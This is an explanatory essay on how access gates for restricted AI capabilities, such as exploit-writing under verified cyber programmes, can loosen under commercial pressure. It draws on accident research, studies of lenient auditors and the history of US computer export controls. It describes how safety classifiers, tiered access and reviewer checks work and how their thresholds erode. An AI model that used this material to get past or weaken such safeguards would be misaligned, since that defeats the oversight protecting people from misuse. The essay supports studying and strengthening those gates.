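# How eligibility criteria for restricted AI capabilities loosen under commercial pressure

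## What an access gate is and how its criteria can change

An access gate is the set of criteria, checks and monitoring that a supplier uses to decide who may use a restricted capability. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use gates for dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful work, chiefly in advanced cybersecurity and biology. Governments and companies used gates long before that, for exports of fast computers, orders of synthetic DNA and prescriptions of fentanyl. The criteria usually change over time. Suppliers revise forms, admit new kinds of customer, speed up reviews and sometimes exclude people who used to qualify. They make some of these changes because of evidence that the risk has fallen, and others almost entirely because they want to sell more.

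### One application, step by step

A hypothetical penetration tester works at a nine-person firm that clients pay to break into their networks and report how it got in. The tester wants an AI model to write a working exploit for a flaw in a client's server, to prove that the flaw matters. The tester applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* under the terms in force in early December 2026.

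Anthropic withholds a kind of help more than a product. Any paying customer can use its Claude models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but a request for an exploit is likely to trigger a safety classifier, an automatic filter that detects and blocks risky requests. Approval relaxes the cyber filters but not the biology filters.

An eligibility criterion is a condition an applicant must meet, such as employer, profession, country or declared use. Anthropic uses tiered access, which means it offers several levels of access to one capability, each with its own criteria and safeguards. The middle level, Red Team Access, covers exploit writing and is open only to organisations whose core work is offensive testing. A freelancer with the same skills and clients could qualify only for the lowest level, Defense Access.

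The firm must then produce evidence. A testing accreditation such as CREST is enough, as is public credit for finding a recently catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Other items are attestations, in which the firm declares that it runs background checks and uses phishing-resistant login methods. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term borrowed from banking, verifies who a customer is and what they do.

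Anthropic's reviewers aim to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has made decisions take longer. They work with the US government on applications for the highest level, which covers testing of systems such as power grids. Even criteria that look mechanical involve judgement. OpenAI, which runs a comparable programme called Daybreak or Trusted Access for Cyber, considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" and tells buyers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its specialised cyber model.

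Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so testers who work for clients get little use from it. Client work needs a second application, under which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished reports. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, by contrast, excludes security services offered to outside parties altogether. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber* form requires the customer to report any material change in its answers, and a false answer is a breach of contract.

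After granting access, Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. It caps Red Team Access at 75 people and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

Renewal can go wrong in ways that no written rule covers. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains of losing access to a technical fault after more than a month of approval, then being told on reverifying that the account was ineligible. OpenAI has acknowledged and apologised for a fault of this kind, and says it judges new applications under current requirements. Outsiders can't tell whether the first check was too generous or the second too strict.

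### Why developers select users at all

If a developer lets everyone in and filters only the words of their requests, a security tester and a thief can ask for an exploit in the same words, and the filter must serve both or refuse both. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made the general case for also controlling how people interact with the system. Structured access means letting people use an AI system, normally on the developer's servers, without giving them the files that would let them copy or alter it.

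Shevlane starts from the problem that dangerous know-how is hard to share selectively, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they often found offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online.

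Keeping the model on a server lets the developer vet users, offer tiers of access, cap the number of queries, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. The developer can also change the rules as it learns, which Shevlane counts as an advantage because it can withdraw a capability that proves unsafe. The same flexibility lets the developer loosen a rule as easily and quickly as it can tighten one.

Proposals for differential access add a second purpose, which is to give defenders earlier or fuller access than others. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. On this view, denying everyone could leave defenders without a capability that attackers have stolen or built themselves.

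Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turned this into a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker need only find the flaw and write an exploit. If a step succeeds with probability κ in each one-week round, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the steps add up. With the paper's probabilities for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, the sums are:

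- attacker with the new model: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks to a working exploit
- defender with the new model: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks to a shipped patch
- attacker left with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or nearly 12 weeks to a working exploit

So the attacker wins the race when both sides have the same model, but loses on average when it is one model behind. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the probabilities, giving the defender a head start was the best policy in 80 to 95% of cases, depending on the models compared. The best head start is shorter when delay costs the developer more.

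The probabilities came from a panel of AI-simulated experts reading benchmark results, so the estimates in weeks are illustrative. A bigger limitation here is that Landolt and colleagues assume a perfect gate, with no attacker using the new model until the head start ends. An attacker who gets past the reviewers has the same model as the defenders. The argument for giving defenders access first therefore depends on how well the criteria distinguish them from attackers.

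In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms access to Mythos Preview as trusted testers, meaning people or organisations that a developer chooses to use a product before, or instead of, the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not obtain the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a starting rate of 1.4%, measured against the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the safer reading is that the extra disclosures gave attackers no visible help, not that attacks became rarer. The findings are also limited because Anthropic chose the firms and because a vendor's fix does not protect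 customers who fail to install it.

Shevlane foresaw the objection that a developer with services to sell may be a poor judge of who should get what, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly warns that the defensive benefit of a closed model depends on the vendor's private allocation decisions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend certification by an independent evaluation body. They regard self-assignment by developers as fast but unverified, and statutory thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own criteria, still judge most applicants themselves, and collect the fees.

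### How a threshold can fall

A threshold is how demanding a criterion is in practice, which depends on both the written rule and how strictly reviewers check it. Anthropic's requirement of two certified testers would set a higher threshold if reviewers looked up each certificate than if they took the firm's word. Drift is any change in the threshold over time, up or down. Erosion is loosening without evidence of lower risk or better safeguards to justify it.

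| Way down | Invented example | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten criterion | "Holds a testing accreditation" becomes "offers testing services" | New wording on a public page |
| Weaker check of the same criterion | Reviewers stop telephoning the client who wrote the reference | Nothing |
| Exceptions | A sales director gets a large customer in before its papers arrive | Nothing, unless someone talks |
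| Faster review | The same four reviewers must now decide in two days, not ten | A shorter published target |
| Resellers and products built on the model | An approved company sells a scanning tool, and its unvetted customers steer the model | The tool's marketing |
| Move to a lower tier | Exploit writing moves from the red-team tier to the tier for all security staff | A changed table of tiers |
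| Removal of the gate | The developer puts the model on general availability, meaning release to any paying customer without special approval | A launch announcement |

Faster review is the most ambiguous of these, because extra staff or better software can shorten the wait without reducing scrutiny. Tier moves can be hard to notice, because what a tier permits on each model can change while the conditions for getting into the tier stay the same. In late November 2026, users in Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two tiers, got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but needed the stricter Red tier for the same relaxation on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI had also said it was working to extend the relaxation on another model, Astra, down to Blue.

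A similar problem arises when the criterion stays the same but the model behind it grows stronger, because each approved user then gets access to more capability. Under Toh and Jain's principle that access should narrow as capability rises, the supplier would have to tighten the criterion.

### Announcement, justification and cause

Disputes about a loosened gate often conflate three questions: whether the supplier announced the change, whether evidence justified it, and whether commercial pressure caused it. The answer to one does not settle the others. Whether a company announces a change does not show whether the change is justified, and a company that loosens a rule to please customers may still be right about the risk.

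A change in the written or applied criteria is unannounced if it takes effect before the supplier tells outsiders. For written criteria, an investigator can compare dated notices and archived copies of the page with the date the change took effect. In one announced tightening, Anthropic was telling Defense Access customers by 2 December 2026 that from 15 December they would need phishing-resistant login and could no longer use long-lived access keys. Archives don't show changes in applied criteria, so for those an investigator needs reviewers' instructions, an audit, testimony from staff, or cases in which similar applicants got different answers.

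Whether loosening a criterion is justified depends on evidence about risk that existed before the decision. That evidence might be a test in which improved classifiers caught more harmful requests, or a low rate of misuse among users already approved. Suppliers also appeal to foreign availability, the argument that a restriction is pointless once buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. This argument requires proof that the other product is equivalent and that the people in question can get it. In one US government test that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 at developing exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, so it would have been hard to argue at the time that public models were equivalent.

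A rise in the number of approved users does not show that the criteria have loosened. Suppose 100 firms apply in spring and the 40 that meet the criteria get in. In autumn, after a well-publicised launch, 1,000 apply and the 400 that meet the criteria get in. Approvals have grown tenfold, but the threshold has not changed. Now suppose instead that only 100 firms apply in autumn and 40 get in, although only 20 meet the old standard. The threshold has dropped, but the number of approvals is the same as in spring. The approval rate is 40% in every case. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* describes the growth of OpenAI's programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but the threshold could have fallen, stayed the same or risen during that growth. A better test would be to submit the same application at two dates and compare the decisions. Even if the threshold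 is shown to have fallen, this counts as erosion only if the supplier had no good evidence to justify lowering it.

Commercial pressure, meaning the influence of revenue, customer complaints, competitors and review costs on a gatekeeper's decisions, is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Timing can be a clue, such as when a company relaxes its criteria a week after a rival's launch. But the launch may also have changed what attackers can buy, so the company may have honestly reassessed the risk. Internal records are stronger evidence, such as a message in which sales staff ask for an exception, a note of who overruled the reviewers, or a bonus tied to approvals. Comparing customers can also help. If a company relaxes a check for paying firms but keeps it for university researchers who pose no greater risk, revenue becomes the likelier explanation.

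## How commercial pressure can move a threshold

A threshold can also fall without anyone asking for an exception or believing they are breaking a rule. Since the 1990s, accident researchers have described this happening on ferries, in the space shuttle programme and in the US military.

### Drift without a decision

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, overwork and accidents. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to carry staff towards accidents. This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff improvise every day and keep the shortcuts that save time or money.

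Extra layers of protection can hide a threshold's movement. If a system has several defences, breaking one usually has no visible effect, so nobody notices. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people in separate departments had made choices about loads, passenger numbers and schedules to keep costs down. None of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

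An access gate also has layers: a check on the applicant, a safety classifier, and monitoring for misuse. A reviewer with a long queue who stops calling referees will probably see nothing go wrong. Meanwhile, the team that runs the classifier may relax it for approved users, assuming that someone called the referees. If Rasmussen is right, thresholds should fall fastest where queues are long and each team relies on the others.

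The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching space shuttles with known faults. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' rubber O-ring seals for years before Challenger broke apart in 1986, and foam striking the shuttle for years before Columbia was lost in 2003. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the warnings were hard to read. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow one with damage. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest came so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

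Reviewers who decide who gets access could similarly come to discount warning signs. If they admit a firm whose client contract is fourteen months old when the limit is twelve, and nothing bad happens, the next reviewer might treat the case as a precedent. Reviewers are also likely to start seeing alerts about approved users as routine, because a penetration tester's ordinary work looks like an attack.

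Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which senior people know about a problem but rely on the project team's own analysis of how serious it is. NASA's launch reviews passed that analysis up the hierarchy and ratified it. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office, but the safety offices at NASA's centres continued to get their funding from the activities they oversaw. A developer's safety team could be in the same position if its budget depends on the product it reviews, or if it sees only summaries written by the people who approve customers.

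Eligibility criteria may loosen under commercial pressure without anyone breaking a rule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls checking three of the most controversial decisions at NASA against the agency's procedures and finding that the supposed violations followed the rules. Vaughan had started with the official view that managers broke rules to launch on time. If eligibility criteria loosen in the same way, an investigator may find a form, a reason and a signature for every exception.

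Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines a 1994 accident in which two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. Snook attributed the accident partly to "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. *Catch the invisible drift*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, adds that experienced staff pass on such local practices by word of mouth and seldom write them down. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) links loose behaviour to procedures that are too tight. This suggests that practice at an access gate will differ most from the rules where the published criteria are most burdensome.

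Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook all worked backwards from disasters, and researchers rarely study organisations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm. These accounts therefore provide little evidence of how often drift ends badly or how fast it happens. They also make it hard to tell drift from learning, because a reviewer who drops a useless check behaves much like one who drops a useful check.

### A seller's cutoff

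A seller may also loosen a gate knowingly because it pays. Let *m* be the profit from approving an applicant, *p* the probability that the applicant will misuse the product, *L* the loss that misuse would cause, and *a* the share of that loss that the seller bears, through lawsuits, lost business or concern for the victims. A seller who weighs profit against expected cost approves the applicant if

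m > p × a × L

which means that it approves anyone whose probability of misuse is below the cutoff

p = m / (a × L).

If approving an applicant earns $10,000 in profit and misuse would cause a $50 million loss, a seller who bears the whole loss (*a* = 1) approves applicants with up to a 0.02% chance of misuse, or 1 in 5,000. A seller who bears a tenth of the loss (*a* = 0.1) goes up to 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Raising the risk cutoff lowers the eligibility threshold, because riskier applicants qualify. An applicant at the 0.2% cutoff brings in $10,000 and imposes an expected loss of $100,000, of which $90,000 falls on others.

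The highest chance of misuse a seller will accept rises in proportion to the profit. If refusing one team would put a $1 million account at risk, a seller who bears the whole loss from misuse will accept a 2% chance of it. This could explain why exceptions go to large customers, although they may also be safer.

Competition affects even a seller who cares a great deal about harm. Let *s* be the probability that a misuser whom the seller refuses gets an equivalent product from a rival. Refusal then prevents only the remaining share of the harm, 1 − *s*, and the cutoff for a seller motivated purely by preventing harm becomes

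p = m / (a × L × (1 − s)).

With *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.2%, the same as for a seller that has no rival and bears only a tenth of the loss. If *s* reaches 1, the seller approves everyone.

Legal liability need not shrink when rivals appear, because a court can hold a seller responsible for its own customer whatever a rival would have done. Suppose liability accounts for a tenth of *L* and concern for victims for the other nine tenths. With *s* = 0.9, the share of *L* that counts is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the cutoff is about 0.11%. The cutoff cannot rise above 0.2%, however many rivals appear.

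Two sellers can also make the foreign-availability argument about each other. Suppose an applicant has a 0.1% chance of misuse and each seller would feel the whole loss. If each expects the other to refuse, the cutoff is 0.02% and both refuse. If each expects the other to approve, with *s* = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.2% and both approve. Each is then right that refusing alone would have prevented little, but both are worse off than if they had both refused, which would have prevented the harm.

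### Complaints are easier to count than misuse

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 are malicious. No reviewer can tell a 1-in-5,000 risk from a 1-in-500 risk by reading an application, so the seller chooses how strict a check to run, watches what happens and adjusts.

| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants refused | 8 | 5 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 2 | 5 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 2,000 | 200 |
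| Total approved | 7,992 | 9,795 |

If every legitimate applicant who is turned away complains, switching to the loose check cuts complaints from 2,000 to 200. Malicious approvals rise from 2 to 5. The seller hears the complaints within days but may never learn of the three extra misusers. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each misuser, there is a 38% chance that the seller will catch no more of them under the loose check than under the strict one. Staff could then honestly report that they had made access much easier for legitimate applicants with no detected increase in misuse.

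A clean record is weak evidence when misuse is this rare, just as safe landings were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* approved users turns out to be a misuser, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 approvals without a single case, assuming monitoring catches every misuser.

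The loose check lets in 1,803 more people, three of them malicious, a rate of about 0.17%, which is between the two cutoffs worked out above. At $10,000 each, the extra approvals bring in about $18 million. If each malicious user causes a $50 million loss, the extra harm is $150 million. A seller who bears a tenth of that harm pays $15 million and comes out about $3 million ahead, but one who bears all of it should keep the strict check.

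This sum leaves out the 1,800 legitimate applicants whom the strict check refuses, and they are the best argument for loosening it. Many will be defenders, and a hospital security team that can't test its own network may suffer an attack it could have prevented. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing suggests that access helps defenders find flaws. In the example, the loose check is better for society overall if each extra legitimate user produces more than about $73,000 in benefits beyond the seller's profit. That seems quite plausible for a team that protects a large hospital, but not for a hobbyist.

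A strict gate is not always the safer choice, because a seller who relaxes it to admit defenders may reduce harm overall. But the seller has to estimate how much harm those defenders will prevent. Counting complaints doesn't provide that estimate, because a complaint from an angry hobbyist counts the same as one from a hospital, and the people whom a misuser will harm don't know they have anything to complain about.

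The seller could also pay for a better check. A check that refused 8 malicious applicants and only 200 legitimate ones would keep nearly all the extra revenue without the extra misuse. Even a seller who bears only a tenth of the loss would prefer it to the loose check if it added less than about $1,500 per applicant to review costs.

### Markets where checkers need the customer's business

Car emissions testing provides extensive data on inspectors who profit from leniency. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most also sell repairs and servicing, which are worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

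Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. The increase is small, but 93% of cars passed anyway, and the researchers estimated that one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, which may matter for AI, where only a few companies sell the strongest models.

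The study was observational, so facilities in busy areas might differ in other ways, but several comparisons make competition the more likely explanation. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. The effect was concentrated in cars from model year 2000 and earlier, for which the rules made cheating easier. Facilities in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. If AI developers behave similarly, a new entrant is more likely than the market leader to loosen first.

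Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, went further and changed who paid the checkers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The going price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other:

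- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- a central fund paid a flat fee high enough to cover the work
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats

At plants that chose their own auditors, audits reported 7% of particulate air pollution readings above the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured at the same plants found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new terms, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. Because the reform made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

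There is similar evidence from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Rasmussen notes that ship owners influence the classification societies, the private bodies that certify their ships.

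An AI developer that vets its own customers has a more direct incentive to be lenient than any of these checkers, because it earns nothing from an applicant it refuses, while a garage collects its test fee whether the car passes or fails. But the developer may also bear a larger share of the loss when its vetting is too lenient. Lenient testing in New York spread a little extra pollution over millions of people who would never trace it to a garage, whereas a cyberattack carried out with a named company's model could embarrass that company far more.

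### What holds a threshold up

Liability and reputation both raise *a*, but only when someone discovers the misuse and traces it to the seller. The power to impose penalties does little by itself. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors for false reports, but false reports were still common. In 2010, New York inspected testing facilities nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet leniency persisted. Bankruptcy also limits liability, since a company with $5 million can pay at most a tenth of a $50 million loss.

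Staff who care about safety can also push back. Rasmussen describes safety campaigns as a counter-pressure that works only while it continues, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He thought it more promising to show people exactly where the limit of safe operation lies than to demand a very wide margin, which people under pressure could erode in unpredictable ways.

Exclusivity gives the seller a commercial reason to keep eligibility criteria strict. A bank may pay a premium for a model that finds flaws before attackers can, and that premium shrinks as more people get the model. If each new approval brings in $10,000 but reduces what existing customers will pay by $4,000, the net profit is $6,000, and the cutoff for a seller who bears the whole loss falls from 0.02% to 0.012%. But exclusivity can also shut out legitimate users, because a seller protecting a premium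 has as much reason to refuse a bank's competitor as to refuse a criminal.

A business also has less reason to be lenient when its customers are unlikely to leave. In New York, owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch garages, and competition did not measurably raise their cars' pass rates. A developer whose model is clearly ahead of its rivals' may be similarly free to refuse people, at least until the rivals catch up.

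Some customers may pay more for strict vetting, because a scandal involving one approved user could end access for all of them. But a customer sees only the published criteria and its own application, so it can't tell how carefully reviewers checked anyone else. A seller with a reputation for strictness could relax those checks and keep charging the same premium until someone traced an attack to an approved account.

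## Export limits on computers, encryption and satellite images, 1990–2020

During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of fast computers, strong encryption and detailed satellite images, which all have civilian and military uses. The companies that made these products pressed for wider access, and by 2020 the government had greatly relaxed all three sets of limits. This happened even though a government's limits ought to be harder to loosen than a seller's, since a government earns no profit from the buyers it approves and normally has to publish its rules.

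The Congressional Research Service (2003) described a dispute between people who thought security had to come first and people who thought controls weakened the country by reducing sales and jobs at its companies. In their arguments, the companies relied heavily on foreign availability, a term defined in US export law. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), tested the government's claims against that definition.

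GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that a product counted as available abroad if buyers in the restricted countries could get it without restriction from non-US sources. The supply also had to be large enough, and the product close enough in quality, to make the US control ineffective. A fast Japanese computer would not count if Japan also refused to sell it to China. In the seller's cutoff above, this definition requires *s*, the chance that a refused buyer gets an equivalent elsewhere, to be close to 1.

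### The speed limit on computers

The rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the calculated maximum rate at which a machine could do arithmetic. The rating did not show how fast the machine would run any particular program. Each extra processor added a little less to the rating than the first. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III Xeon chip and 8,983 MTOPS, about seven times as much, for a machine with eight.

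In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. A February 1994 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised that figure, and the new limit was 1,500. The bureau was the part of the Commerce Department that ran export licensing. In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits again and sorted countries into four tiers:

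- Tier 1, 28 countries including Japan and most of Western Europe: no licence at any speed
- Tier 2, 106 countries including South Korea, Brazil and South Africa: a licence above 10,000 MTOPS
- Tier 3, 50 countries including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia: a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for buyers with military or weapons links
- Tier 4, seven countries including Iran, Iraq and North Korea: a near-total ban

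Five more rises followed in six years. The table gives the fastest computer that a US company could export without a licence, in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
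| January 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit of 190,000 MTOPS was nearly a thousand times the limit of 195 that applied until early 1994. Most of that rise kept pace with faster chips. For civilian buyers in China or Russia, the limit hardly moved between 1998 and 2004 relative to the PCs that ordinary shops sold. In 1998, a desktop PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 7,000 equaled about 17 such PCs. By early 2001, a new PC rated about 4,000, and the limit of 85,000 equaled 21. New desktops in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000, so the limit of 190,000 equaled between 16 and 32.

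Military buyers gained much more. Their limit rose from the equivalent of about five PCs in 1998 to 21 in early 2001. The biggest change came in a Federal Register (2000) notice of 13 October, which put the August announcement into effect and ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers in tier 3. This removed an eligibility criterion, a change not reflected in the headline figure, which rose from 20,000 to 28,000.

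Tying the limit to PC performance is a fair way to spare ordinary products from licensing, but it is less suited to slowing weapons work, because designing a warhead doesn't get harder when PCs get faster. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers looking for gaps in their programme. The limit had already passed that level in 1999 for civilian buyers and in 2000 for military buyers.

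### The evidence for the 1996 rise

Before the 1996 decision, the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" worldwide and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis behind either conclusion. The study argued that the cost of tracking so many machines was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate that cost. The departments had also asked the researchers to examine what countries such as China could do with the machines. The researchers did not do so, explaining that the government did not collect the necessary information.

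Officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen the limit of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) for military buyers, when the study had found that exports of computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to.

GAO then looked at the market and found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated sales abroad. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not give usable figures. One German company had sold several machines to tier 3 countries. Japan and Germany had their own export controls, while China, India and Russia built few machines, and those were less powerful. GAO concluded that tier 3 buyers could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

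The 1996 rules also moved a know-your-customer check from the government to exporters, who now decided whether tier 3 buyers of computers below 7,000 MTOPS were civilian. Approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to separate civilian from military buyers, especially in China. One company's "end-use statements" came from resellers rather than the people who would use the machines.

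The results were poor. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. US officials could visit exported machines to confirm their location, but they couldn't tell from a visit what the machines were doing. China did not allow such visits until 1998.

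### Congress adds notice and a wait

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. The idea came from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that had asked Congress to require licences for all tier 3 exports above 2,000 MTOPS. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes the result as the first reversal of its kind in recent history. The computer industry and the administration fought it, and Vice President Al Gore was among those who contacted members of Congress.

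The act left the 1996 licence limits in place but added a lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, above which exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to other agencies, and if any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

The president could raise the notice level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The text, which the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 50* reproduce, requires the report to cover at least three things:

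- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

Congress required the president to provide an explanation and allow time to read it. It did not require the president to find that the computers were available abroad, or to lower the level if the security assessment came out badly.

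William Reinsch, who ran export administration at Commerce, predicted that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious". He had testified in April 1997 that US companies were exporting about two computers a week that the rule would cover. Between February 1998 and September 2000, the government received 3,764 completed notices, or about 27 a week. The agencies had more to review as ordinary machines grew faster, which is a legitimate reason to raise the level.

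The notices also led the government to withhold approval for some exports. *Export Controls* (Westin 2001), a GAO managing director's testimony to a Senate committee, reported that Commerce asked for a licence application in response to 204 notices. It denied 12 of those applications and returned 153 without approval, some because of concerns about the buyer and some because they were incomplete. The government therefore withheld approval in about 4% of all notified exports, at least on that application.

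The 180-day wait delayed only part of the loosening announced in July 1999. Exports to civilian buyers became easier at once. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) applied the wait only to the notice level, and the higher limit for military buyers took effect with it in early 2000. The next two announcements each came within about three weeks of the previous notice level taking effect. Reinsch had warned that a long wait would "create an incentive to do something sooner rather than later", and the administration seems to have scheduled its announcements around the wait.

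Computer exporters supported a bill to shorten the congressional review period, and the U.S. Senate held a hearing on it in May 2000. On 30 October 2000 Congress reduced the period to 60 days, not counting days when either house had adjourned at the end of a session. The administration had asked for 30 to 60 days in 1997.

President Clinton used the shorter wait almost immediately. On 10 January 2001, ten days before leaving office, he announced that the notice level would rise from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. The report went to Congress on 19 January, and the new level took effect on 20 March. This was the first time the administration had set the notice level as high as the licence limit, and it ended routine advance review of tier 3 exports below 85,000 MTOPS. Westin presented GAO's criticisms to the Senate five days before the change took effect.

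### Three required answers, seldom all given

None of the five increases in the limits after the act came with the full justification Congress had asked for. In July 1999 the administration discussed foreign supply and military uses but replaced the security assessment with an account of how important a strong computer industry was to national security. GAO could not judge the new limits because the administration had not defined its key terms. The new limits, 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, seem to have been chosen to be just high enough for computers using Intel's next Xeon chips. Intel expected computers with four and eight of these chips, rated at 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS, to reach the market by July 2000.

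GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) again found that, for the two rises in 2000, the administration had listed only selected military uses and had not said how they would affect security. But GAO also gave the best argument for loosening, which was that buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that worked as one machine. A US nuclear weapons laboratory had confirmed that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, so a licence limit of 28,000 MTOPS on single machines could not stop a capable buyer from reaching that level. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had a cluster of its own.

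GAO's experts said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff without a vendor's software had to do much of the scheduling by hand. Even so, a limit near 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was defensible by late 2000. The move to 85,000 in January 2001 was slightly early. The administration based it on clusters that the Defense Department expected by the end of that year, and computers up to that limit could run all but four of the 194 militarily significant applications in a government-sponsored study.

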